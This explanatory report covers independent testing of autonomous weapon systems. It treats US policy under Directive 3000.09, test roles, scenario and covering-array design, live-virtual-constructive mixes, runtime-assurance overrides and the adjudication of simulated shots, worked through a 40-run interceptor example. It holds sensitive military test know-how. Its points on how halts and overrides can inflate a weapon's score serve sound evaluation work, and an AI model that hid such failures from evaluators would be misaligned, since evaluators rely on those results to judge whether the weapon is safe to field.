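# Independent Evaluation of Autonomous Combat Systems in Staged and Simulated Engagements

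## What a staged engagement is and who takes part

A staged engagement is a planned fight, live or simulated, that a military holds to test a weapon, and in which some or all of the weapon effects are not real. For example, missiles are not fired, or a computer simulates the enemy, so somebody has to judge who would have hit whom. Armed forces have long tested aircraft, tanks and air defences this way. They now also test autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack a target without further action by an operator. Most of the public record on such testing is American, so the institutions and vocabulary in it are mostly American too.

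Real combat would be the most convincing test, but testers cannot choose when an enemy attacks or have the same attack repeated with one thing changed, and they often cannot find out afterwards what was really in the air. Militaries would also have to field the weapon before testing it, although the test should inform the decision to field it. Live fire on a range solves part of the problem, because an interceptor can shoot down real target drones with nobody aboard. But testers cannot let it fire at crewed aircraft, and attacking a friendly one is among the worst mistakes it could make. They therefore have to look for that mistake with the weapon's effects switched off or simulated.

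A run is one complete trial of a staged engagement, from its start conditions to its end. The system under test is the weapon together with its software version and its human operators. Strictly, changing any of these, even through an overnight software update, makes it a different system.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop, because they choose and attack targets unless someone intervenes.

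A person on the ground flies a remotely piloted aircraft and chooses what it attacks. A semi-autonomous weapon flies itself to a target an operator chose. The usual example is a fire-and-forget missile, which may track the target and steer itself all the way in. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how specific the operator's choice was. A weapon sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a target group, while one sent to find and attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

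The same hardware can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is used. The directive treats a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous only if it relies on tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A tester therefore needs to know which mode and tactics a run is testing.

Not all other governments have adopted this wording. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that there is no internationally agreed definition and that many participants in the debate borrowed the American one of 2012. The 2023 text changed "human operator" to "operator", which probably matters little because its glossary defines an operator as a person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still considers the lack of agreement on what the term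 means a critical gap.

### Live, virtual and constructive engagements

Testers sort staged engagements by how much of them is real. In a live engagement, real people use real equipment. For example, an interceptor without a warhead takes off from a range and chases target drones while its crew watches from the ground. In a virtual engagement, real people work in simulators. Soldiers might sit at a copy of the interceptor's console and supervise its response to a simulated attack. In a constructive engagement, a computer simulates both the equipment and the people, including the soldier at the console, and can run the engagement a thousand times in a night. Tests often mix the types, for instance by adding simulated drones to a real interceptor's sensor data.

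These labels fit autonomous software awkwardly because they sort engagements by where the people are. In a constructive engagement, the airframe is simulated, but the real targeting software can run unaltered. Evaluators can therefore learn more from a constructive run about an autonomous weapon than about a crewed one, whose pilot must also be simulated. This advantage holds only if the simulated sensor data resemble what real sensors would produce.

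### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check the weapon against its specification, and the developer usually takes part. In operational testing, typical military users operate the weapon under realistic conditions, so that evaluators can judge whether it works in its mission. If the interceptor loses track of a drone in a developmental run, the engineers can stop, patch the software and try again, but in an operational run the evaluator has to count the lost drone as a result.

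Soldiers can take part in both developmental and operational tests. Extracts from the Department of Defense's 2020 instruction on testing (Department of Defense, 2023) call for developmental tests in which actual operators work through scenarios from end to end. These tests take place in a controlled setting and are meant partly to reduce risk in the operational test that follows.

In December 2024, the American rules for operational testing moved to a separate instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), which also covers systems bought outside the standard acquisition process. A companion, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), deals with AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both also cover "live fire test and evaluation", which is easy to mistake for a staged engagement with real ammunition. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*,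 live fire testing mainly examines how vulnerable a system is and what an attack on it would do to the people using it.

### The roles, and who may combine them

| Role | Task | Who usually fills it in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Builds the weapon and its software, and fixes faults | A company |
| Programme office | Manages the purchase: requirements, money, schedule | A team inside a military service |
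| Operators | Activate the weapon, supervise it and, where the design allows, stop it | Troops like those who will use it in war |
| Opposing force | Plays the enemy | Service members, contractors or software |
| Adjudicator | Rules on whether a simulated shot hit and what damage it did | Test staff, often with a computer model |
| Evaluator | Judges from the results how well the system did | A service's test organisation; for larger programmes, the Pentagon test office as well |
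| Fielding official | Decides whether troops get the weapon | A senior acquisition official or, for many autonomous weapons, three officials together |

The Pentagon test office is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983.

Some roles can overlap with little harm. Operators and the opposing force can come from the same service, so long as the opposing force has no reason to lose. The evaluator's staff can adjudicate the shots if they set the rules before the first run. The developer's engineers belong in developmental runs, which aim to find faults, because they know where to look. More serious problems arise when the organization that built or is buying the weapon also judges it. An independent evaluator is one that did not build the system, does not sell it, and does not answer to those who manage its purchase.

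American policy separates these roles less. Directive 3000.09 makes the head of each military department responsible for designing and developing autonomous weapons and for their developmental and operational testing. One service can therefore run the programme office, supply the operators and the opposing force, adjudicate the shots and write the evaluation. Outside the service, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees and evaluates developmental testing. The Pentagon test office approves operational test plans for major programmes and any others under its oversight, and makes its own evaluation of those systems. It also sits on the working group that supports the senior officials who approve fielding, but does not approve fielding itself.

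A reorganisation that began in autumn 2026 could bring together more of the roles that usually belong to different organisations. One body could use autonomous weapons, help to buy them and influence which tests come first. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, set up Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), reads his memorandum as leaving a single Pentagon office, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, able to influence funding, procurement and testing priorities for autonomous systems across the services. The project's leaders want the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that they planned to consult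 Congress by the end of 2026 on giving it acquisition powers, and noted that the defense secretary could delegate available authorities if Congress did not legislate. None of this puts the command in charge of evaluating its own weapons, and Greenberg Traurig expects most buying to stay with the services.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires before fielding

The testing requirement applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike, whatever route a weapon took through the acquisition system and whether or not the Pentagon test office oversees it. Under the Department of Defense's directive, each system must go through rigorous checks of its hardware and software and through realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests have to include:

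- performance in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures
- analysis of emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated
- for systems that use AI, evidence that the AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new data

After the initial operational test, further changes to the system need their own testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features.

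The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated, keep its engagements within the time and area commanders intended, and be robust enough to minimise failures. It sets no pass mark or minimum number of runs. Officials have to decide case by case how much confidence is sufficient, based on what an unintended engagement could do.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three officials before fielding: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify, among other things, that testing assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They must also verify that the system, its training and its tactics have been shown to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over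 the use of force". A purely constructive test could hardly show that, since it has no humans in it. The British standard is worded as "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site, so British testers may have to demonstrate something slightly different.

In the directive, fielding means placing any weapon, including a prototype, into operational use. It does not include tests, exercises or experiments, so a prototype needs fielding approval to be sent to a war but not to take part in a staged engagement.

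A weapon can bypass the three-person review through an exemption or a waiver, but it must still be tested. The exemption mainly covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels against other machines and munitions. Where people are at the base or on board, it covers local defence against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant a waiver in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a public database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration.

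The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive applies only to the department. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, points out that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, an active user of armed drones.

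These rules date from January 2023 and may have changed. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter what would offset the risks of a revision that compressed testing. He also raised concerns about faster fielding and weaker human judgement (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 wording is worth checking against any newer text.

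There is a separate push for speed with weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (ExecutiveGov) summarises a memorandum of 28 September 2026 under which a service must use test results that another service has already accepted if its own commanders face the same threat. Officials are also to grant interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk. These details may differ in the final version, because Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance that appears to be the same document (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If the reuse requirement stands, a single set of runs could support decisions in other services as well as the one that held them.

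### An example: forty runs of an interceptor

An autonomous interceptor that guards an air base has to stop drone attacks and spare friendly aircraft flying nearby. If an operator supervises the interceptor and can call it off, it probably qualifies for the exemption from senior review, but the service that wants it must still test it.

The testers run a staged engagement 40 times. In each run, drones attack while a friendly aircraft is present. The interceptor stops the attack in 34 runs and never engages the friendly aircraft.

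The programme office would like to report that the weapon works 85% of the time and is safe around friendly aircraft. Do the 40 runs support those claims?

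## How the engagement is built: scenarios, opponents and safety limits

Whether the 40 runs support the programme office's claims depends first on what happened in them. If every run sent the same four drones from the north on a clear afternoon, the 85% figure applies only to those conditions, and another run of the same kind would add little.

### From the mission to a list of conditions

Test designers start from the mission. The Department of Defense's non-binding *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends breaking the mission down until the team knows what the system must do, where, when, with whom and how. The "how" needs particular care with an autonomous weapon. The interceptor could stop every drone by flying through the path of friendly aircraft coming in to land, which a human pilot would know not to do without being told. The Department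 of Defense points out that plans for crewed systems leave many such assumptions unstated, and that someone has to write them down when the system is autonomous.

For an air base, this work might produce two scenarios: a mass attack at night, and a small attack timed for the moment when friendly aircraft return. Within each scenario the designers list what can vary:

- terrain, such as hills that hide low-flying drones
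- light and weather
- jamming of radio links, radar or satellite navigation
- civilians, both in the air and underneath the fight
- friendly forces: how many, how close, and whether their identification equipment works
- the attack itself: numbers, speed, direction and decoys

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. It advises testers to narrow these down in stages by simulating large batches of runs, setting aside the conditions in which the weapon is sure to fail or sure to succeed easily, and using the expensive live runs where the outcome is in doubt. This is a sensible use of money, but it makes a success rate harder to interpret. A weapon that wins 85% of runs picked for their difficulty is probably better than one that wins 85% of easy runs, but neither figure predicts how often either weapon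 would win in a war.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose the testers choose five conditions with three levels each: light, weather, jamming, civilian air traffic, and the position of the friendly aircraft. That gives 243 combinations. At two live runs a day, trying each combination once would take four months.

A common shortcut is to make sure that every level of each condition occurs at least once with every level of each other condition. Five conditions form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 90 pairings to cover. One run covers ten of them at once. No plan can therefore do the job in fewer than nine runs, and SigmaZone, which sells test-design software, gives 11 as enough. This plan does it in 11:

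| Run | Light | Weather | Jamming | Civilian traffic | Friendly aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Day | Clear | None | None | Distant |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Light | Some | Crossing |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Light | Some | Nearby |
| 4 | Dusk | Fog | None | Some | Nearby |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Heavy | None | Nearby |
| 6 | Dusk | Rain | Light | Dense | Distant |
| 7 | Day | Fog | Heavy | Dense | Nearby |
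| 8 | Dusk | Clear | Heavy | Dense | Crossing |
| 9 | Night | Rain | None | Dense | Crossing |
| 10 | Night | Fog | Light | None | Crossing |
| 11 | Night | Fog | Heavy | Some | Distant |

Mathematicians call such a plan a covering array. Statisticians often prefer an orthogonal array, in which every combination occurs equally often, but NIST (2016), the American standards institute, notes that an orthogonal array does not always exist for a given set of conditions. A covering array always exists and never has to be larger than an orthogonal array for the same conditions.

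The plan misses many combinations of three conditions. Runs 7 and 11 combine fog with heavy jamming, run 10 combines fog with a crossing friendly aircraft, and run 8 combines heavy jamming with a crossing friendly aircraft, but no run has all three. That could be the most dangerous case, because fog blinds the interceptor's camera and jamming blocks the friendly aircraft's identification signal. With only one of these problems, the interceptor still has another way to recognise the aircraft. There are 270 possible three-way combinations, and 11 runs can cover at most 110 of them. A fault that needs one exact setting of all five conditions has less than a 5% chance of turning up.

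According to SigmaZone, 37 runs are enough to cover every three-way combination, which would fit within the interceptor's 40. Whether the extra runs are useful depends on how many conditions it usually takes to cause a failure. Moura's *Combinatorial Testing and Covering Arrays* describes software studies in which testing all pairs could find 70% of faults and testing all triples 90%, though some faults needed six conditions at once. Among 109 recalled medical devices, testing all pairs would have caught 97% of the flaws. None of these figures comes from weapons. Their cameras and radars respond to gradual changes in weather, which three levels represent only crudely.

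The guarantee also assumes that a faulty combination fails every time it occurs, as the definition in JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* shows. If fog makes the interceptor misidentify a friendly aircraft once in ten attempts, a plan that tries each combination once or twice will probably miss the fault.

### Starting, stopping and briefing the enemy

Start conditions can decide the result of an engagement. They include each participant's position, speed and ammunition, the software version, and what the operators know about the coming attack. In 2023 the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that AI software can fly, fought the first live dogfights between an AI-flown jet and human pilots, under a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, some began head-to-head and others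 with one aircraft at a disadvantage. A win shows much less when the winner started in the better position. The programme manager declined to disclose the results because they were classified.

A run might stop when the last drone is down, when one reaches the base, when time runs out, or when the safety officer calls a halt. If it stops at the first kill, testers can't learn whether the interceptor would have run out of ammunition. Testers also need to decide in advance how to count safety halts. Suppose four of the interceptor's six unsuccessful runs were halts. Excluding those runs would raise its score from 34 out of 40 (85%) to 34 out of 36 (94%), so flying dangerously would have improved the result.

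The opposing force needs to know its mission, its equipment, the limits of the range and how much it may learn about the weapon. The choice of mission matters most. A commander ordered to fly drones past the interceptor at set times will provide targets, while one ordered to destroy the aircraft parked on the base will look for a way around the interceptor.

### Scripted opponents and free play

A scripted opposing force carries out the same attack in every run, so testers can change one thing, such as the software version, and see whether the result changes. They can also reproduce a failure for the engineers. A coverage plan like the one above needs this control. The drawback is that somebody wrote the script before seeing how the weapon behaves.

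In free play, the opposing force chooses its own tactics within the safety rules and can use what it saw in one run to change them for the next. Suppose the interceptor always chases the drone that is closing fastest. In the scripted attack all the drones fly at the same speed, so this habit does no harm and goes unnoticed. A free-playing commander might see the interceptor turn towards a drone that happened to speed up, and in the next run send one fast decoy from the east and everything else from the west. Running all 243 combinations of the five conditions against the original script would not have exposed the fault, because it lies in how the weapon responds to the enemy's choices, and the script keeps those fixed.

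This is the idea behind what the Department of Defense calls adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces and hostile AI probe a system for weak points and testers adapt the attacks as they learn more about it. The department's guidebook also mentions two drawbacks: repeated attacks wear out equipment, and the testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

DARPA used several kinds of opponent in its AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest between AI pilots from eight teams. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), practice opponents included DARPA's own agents with set behaviours, such as flying like a cruise missile, as well as rival teams' agents and expert fighter pilots. The imitation cruise missile tested whether an agent could chase a target, while rival teams and human pilots had a reason to look for the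 agent's bad habits.

Free-play runs are not repeats of one another, so an average over them means little. A defeat may owe more to a brilliant opposing commander than to a weak weapon, and the opposing force may win by exploiting a rule of the range that would not exist in war. Still, Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against adaptive adversaries, so a scripted opponent alone is unlikely to satisfy it. Testers could reasonably start with scripts, move to free play once the weapon copes with them, and turn every successful attack into a new script. They can then rerun that script after each software patch, ideally without having shown it to the developer.

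### Joining live and simulated forces

A mass drone attack is expensive to stage and crowds the airspace, so testers often use the real weapon and simulate the enemy. The US Navy did this at a sea range in California in December 2025. AI software flew two real BQM-177As, jet drones that normally serve as targets, alongside a virtual F/A-18 fighter against two simulated adversary aircraft, according to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command. The virtual fighter directed the drones to defend patrol areas. The real drones responded when the simulated adversaries moved in, according to the Navy statement in Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that the X-62A has also flown against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons.

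The point where the simulated enemy enters the weapon's software determines what such a run can test. If testers insert a finished track, such as a hostile aircraft 40 kilometres away and closing, the run tests how the weapon responds to an enemy but not whether it would have found or recognised one. Testers can include recognition by feeding simulated raw signals into the sensor's processing, so long as those signals resemble real ones. Readings from different sensors can also conflict. A real infrared camera pointed at a simulated drone shows only empty sky, so software that checks the camera against the radar might discard the track.

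The alternative is to use a real opponent and simulate only the shot. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Makes Another Autonomous Aerial Intercept in Company-Funded Demo with MQ-20 Avenger* (2026) describes a flight by the company's uncrewed jet against a crewed aircraft. The jet found and tracked its target with a real infrared sensor and then simulated an attack, according to UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Conducts Autonomous Aerial Intercept with MQ-20 Avenger*. The flight tested detection against only one aircraft, but inserting finished tracks cannot test detection at all.

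| Mixture | What it can test | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real weapon, simulated enemy | How the real aircraft flies and responds, even to a mass attack | Finding and recognising real targets |
| Real weapon, real enemy, simulated shot | Sensors and manoeuvres against real aircraft | Weapon effects, very close passes, attacks too large to stage |
| Real operators at consoles, everything else simulated | Whether operators notice and stop a bad engagement | Real sensors and airframe, and the pressure of real danger |
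| Everything simulated | Thousands of combinations of conditions | Human judgement, and anything the models omit |

The Department of Defense recommends starting with mostly simulated elements and adding people and real equipment as the system matures. The first real equipment can be a stand-in for the final system. The department's guidebook describes a progression from simulated physics models to small drones, then to the X-62A and finally to the intended aircraft. The software may behave differently on an airframe that turns or accelerates differently, so good results on a stand-in do not establish how the final weapon will perform.

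Published accounts do not always make clear how a test mixed live and virtual aircraft. General Atomics' *Newest Groundbreaking GA-ASI Autonomous Jet Demo Includes Successful Simulated Shoot-Down* (2025) announced a simulated kill in an exercise that used both. The Aviationist (2025) reported that neither General Atomics nor its software partner had disclosed the scenario, the distance to the target, or how the jet detected it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the jet found a real aircraft or received a simulated track.

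In American tests, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat beyond it, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Much of this work involves Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes an October 2026 test in which an F-22 pilot gave one of these jets broad orders and left it to work out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. By November several had flown together and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The Air Force also planned to include them in a large exercise, Emerald Flag, for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make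 Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Long-range combat depends heavily on sensors and data links, so a simulated enemy leaves out more of what decides the outcome than it does in a dogfight.

### How safety limits change what testers measure

The X-62A team flew defensive manoeuvres first, then nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

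A minimum distance cuts off the last moments of a fight. If both sides have to turn away at 2,000 feet, testers never see what the software would do at 500 feet, and either side can learn to exploit the required turn. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A's tests lack "non-cooperative adversaries", real-world sensors and contested environments. Human pilots flew against it, but an opponent who keeps to agreed distances is still cooperating to some extent.

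Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two safety pilots sat in the X-62A during the flights leading up to the dogfights and never had to take control from the AI. Having pilots aboard still limits a test, because the aircraft cannot turn harder than a human body can stand, and a pilot who takes over early ends the run before anyone knows whether the software was making a mistake.

Safety rules inside the software also matter. In simulation, the X-62A's AI consistently beat human pilots, but under rules that did not stop it from overloading the airframe. The team added limits to prevent this before the live flights, so the version that won in simulation was less restricted than the one that flew. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, so strictly speaking those flights tested a series of different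 systems.

Another safeguard is runtime assurance, separate software that monitors the autonomous system and can override it. It compares measurements such as position, speed and equipment health with limits the engineers have set. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, the software steers it to safety or hands control to a simpler backup. The Department of Defense says this lets testers try riskier behaviour, but that defining the limits and checking them in real time is a significant challenge.

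Some overrides adjust commands gradually instead of taking over completely. In September 2024, researchers flew one on the X-62A that blended a human pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar filter that altered a neural-network pilot's commands in simulation. With blending, the override may not take over at any clear moment, and evaluators cannot tell from the flight path alone how much of the flying the weapon did itself.

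Whether the override is part of the weapon or the test range affects the claim that the interceptor never engaged the friendly aircraft. In three of the 40 runs, for example, the interceptor might have started to attack that aircraft before the override steered it away. If the weapon will carry the same override in war, the override is part of the system under test and the claim holds. If the override is only there for the test range, evaluators should treat those runs as failures. An override can also make a weapon look worse than it is, for example by breaking off a valid attack near the edge of the range. Evaluators therefore need a record of what the software commanded as well as what the aircraft did.

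The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence for certification when a weapon carries a validated override. This is reasonable for limits the override can measure directly, such as altitude or the edge of an area. It is much less convincing for preventing attacks on friendly aircraft, because the override has to identify the aircraft as friendly. If it relies on the same camera and identification signal as the weapon, both are likely to be wrong at the same time.

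Some safety limits could be looser for uncrewed weapons. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends broader test safety policies for autonomous systems because they pose a different risk to human life than crewed systems do. Broader policies would help in runs where nobody is in the air, but they would not help much in the interceptor's most important runs if the friendly aircraft has a crew.

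### What the ranges lack

In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) says that ranges need stand-in systems and test environments for uncrewed systems that are permanently available and up to date. They also need safe areas where several systems can operate together, assigned radio frequencies, and instruments that record the effect on the mission. To speed up work on autonomous systems, DOT&E wants a credible synthetic range, where real hardware and software can run under realistic simulated conditions.

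DOT&E says American and enemy systems have both outgrown the airspace available on open-air ranges. It also wants the services to connect more autonomous systems to Open-Air Battle Shaping, which combines live aircraft and ground threats with modelled weapons in real time. To test ships' defensive lasers, the Navy will need realistic stand-ins for swarms of enemy drones. The Department of Defense says the few test tools built for autonomy mostly serve a single programme. CNAS recommends shared simulation tools and threat models.

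The interceptor runs with heavy jamming and a large swarm are likely to be the hardest to hold live, because a range may not have the frequencies, airspace and drones they need. Testers will be tempted to simulate these runs instead. But a full simulation would not test the interceptor's real camera and radar, and jamming and crowded skies are the conditions most likely to confuse them.

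## How simulated shots are ruled hits or misses

If the interceptor fires no live ammunition in its 40 runs, each of its 34 successes depends on a ruling that simulated shots would have brought the drones down. To make these rulings, testers mostly use lasers and detectors, computed projectile paths, geometric firing zones or human umpires, often in combination.

Johnston, Nolan and Caldwell (2015), in *Capability Assessment of Test and Live Training Systems for Real-Time Casualty Assessment*, list the requirements for adjudication that the Pentagon test office set out in its annual report for 2012. The office wanted the outcomes of simulated fights to reflect the lethality and survivability of the weapons on both sides. It also wanted the fighting to be realistic enough to make soldiers respond to what is happening around them, and a record of every participant's position, shots and damage.

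### Lasers and worn detectors

Each weapon has a laser aligned with its barrel, and each soldier or vehicle is fitted with detectors. When a soldier fires a blank, the laser sends out a coded pulse that identifies the weapon. If the pulse reaches a detector, a computer on the target reads the code and checks whether that weapon could harm that target, so that a rifle cannot destroy a tank. For a vehicle, the computer may draw a random number to choose between a near miss, the loss of movement, the loss of the gun and total destruction. A buzzer or flashing light signals the result to the crew.

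Lasers let players learn the outcome immediately, but they can produce wrong rulings. Leaves and smoke can block a laser where a bullet would go straight through. A laser also reaches its target almost instantly, while a bullet averaging 800 metres per second needs about 0.6 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time, a drone crossing at 40 metres per second moves 25 metres. A simple laser system therefore registers a miss when a gunner correctly aims ahead of the drone and a hit when the gunner wrongly aims straight at it.

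Dirty or covered detectors make a player harder to kill, and a badly aligned laser makes an accurate shot register as a miss. The method hardly works for a missile that steers itself, because the laser only shows where the launcher was pointing when it fired.

According to Johnston and colleagues, the US Army's test command planned to replace adjudication equipment built only for tests with training equipment. They asked two experts on the Bradley armoured vehicle how well live training supported the crew's tasks. For 77 of 101 tasks, the experts rated live training borderline or worse at making one system respond accurately and on time to another, which is roughly what a simulated shot has to do. The evidence is thin because it comes from two people and one vehicle, and Johnston and colleagues warn against concluding that the training is inadequate. Still, training equipment may be too crude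 to measure how often a weapon kills, even if it is good enough to teach a crew to take cover.

### Tracked positions and a random draw

Testers can also track the shooter and the target and calculate what a real shot would have done. For one shot by the interceptor, the steps are:

1. Instruments on the interceptor and the drone report their positions, speeds and directions.
2. When the interceptor's software orders a shot, a computer notes the time and where the weapon was pointing.
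3. The computer works out the projectile's path, including gravity, drag and, for a missile, steering.
4. It checks whether the path comes close enough to where the drone will be by then, and whether a hill or building is in the way.
5. If the shot is valid, it looks up the kill probability for that weapon, target, distance and angle.
6. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the kill probability is 0.7, a draw of 0.42 destroys the drone and a draw of 0.83 leaves it flying.

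This method can handle moving targets and guided missiles, so it suits the interceptor better than lasers do, but small measurement errors can change its rulings. An error of 0.06 degrees in the weapon's measured direction moves the shot by about a metre at a distance of one kilometre, enough to change whether it hits a small drone. If the clocks on the two aircraft differ by a tenth of a second, the computer misplaces a drone flying at 40 metres per second by four metres. If the computer's map omits a hangar, the computer can record a hit that the hangar would have blocked.

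Step 5 usually relies on a table of precalculated values because a detailed damage calculation would take too long. *An Analysis of Engagement Algorithms for Real-Time Weapons Effects* (Mann, Fisher and colleagues, 2005) describes such tables as extremely valuable for this purpose but at times misunderstood. One easy mistake is to use a value outside the conditions it came from. For example, a kill probability measured against drones that fly straight will probably be too high for drones that dodge. Another easy mistake is to count misses twice. Some tables give the chance that a hit destroys the target, and others give the chance that a shot both hits and destroys it. If the computer has already ruled out the misses in step 4, using the second kind of table makes the weapon look too weak.

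### Firing zones and accumulated damage

Simulator designers can replace the projectile with a shape in front of the weapon, usually a cone with a minimum and maximum distance. Many times a second, the simulator checks whether the opponent is inside the shape. If so, it subtracts some of the opponent's health, often more at close range. The opponent dies when its health reaches zero.

This method involves no randomness, so the same movements should always produce the same result. Its errors come from the sharp edge of the cone and the way damage adds up. Damage drops from full to none at the edge, whereas a real burst of gunfire spreads out. Ten separate tenths of a second on target also count as much as one full second, although a real pilot would have little hope of timing ten bursts that well.

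### Human umpires

An umpire follows the players or watches them on a screen. When the umpire sees a shot, they judge whether it was possible, consult a table or rule book, may roll a die, and tell the target what happened. Umpires can rule on mines and artillery, which lasers simulate poorly, and can overrule a computer that has let a missile pass through a hangar. They can also supply information the computer lacks, such as whether soldiers had taken cover before simulated shells landed.

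Umpires miss shots, disagree with one another and may favour their own service's weapon without meaning to. Someone who has watched the interceptor succeed all morning may rule its doubtful shots as hits in the afternoon. With autonomous weapons, nobody can rule fairly on 20 drones and several shots a second as they happen. It helps to have two umpires review recordings and rule independently, without knowing which software version flew, but their rulings come too late to remove anyone from the fight.

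Whichever method they use, testers should count a shot at the friendly aircraft as a failure even if the adjudicator rules that it missed, because the interceptor still chose the wrong target.

### What the assumed kill probability does to the score

Suppose the testers assume that each valid shot by the interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying a drone. If the interceptor fires twice and the shots are independent, the drone has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of surviving both, so the interceptor has a 0.91 chance of destroying it. If the true chance per shot is 0.5, the chance of destroying the drone with two shots is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

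The interceptor flew and aimed identically in both cases, so the difference of 16 percentage points comes entirely from a number the evaluator chose before the test.

The gap grows with the size of the attack. If the interceptor gets two shots at each of four drones, the probability that it destroys all four is 0.91⁴, or about 0.69, under the testers' assumption, but 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, with the true value.

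The calculation also assumes that the two shots are independent. If the first shot fails because the warhead barely damages that type of drone, the second will probably fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the two shots always succeed or fail together, the chance of a kill stays at 0.7.

Evaluators can report results for several kill probabilities instead of one. This works well for a single exchange of fire but less well for a long fight. With a lower kill probability, a drone that the adjudicator removed in the first minute might have reached the base or drawn fire away from other drones, and no recording shows what it would have done. *Correcting Casualty Estimates* describes this difficulty in military field experiments, where wrongly assessed kills affect the rest of the simulated battle and can distort the casualty estimates. The paper argues that analysts can correct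 the initial estimates for such errors. Evaluators of the interceptor could check the effect more directly by simulating the whole fight again with different kill probabilities and reporting those results separately from the live ones.

### When a killed player stays in the fight

After a simulated kill, a drone keeps flying until somebody removes it from the exercise, and in the meantime it can draw fire or attack, unlike a drone that has really been shot down. At 40 metres per second, a five-second delay brings it 200 metres closer to the base. The interceptor's sensors still detect it approaching, so the interceptor's software may fire again and waste a shot needed for the next drone.

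Delay in removing a drone that has been hit can also turn a win into a draw. Suppose the interceptor hits an armed enemy drone, and the drone shoots back two seconds later. If removal takes three seconds, the drone is still active and its shot can count as a kill. Testers can compare the times afterwards and cancel the second shot, but the interceptor will already have missed the rest of the run.

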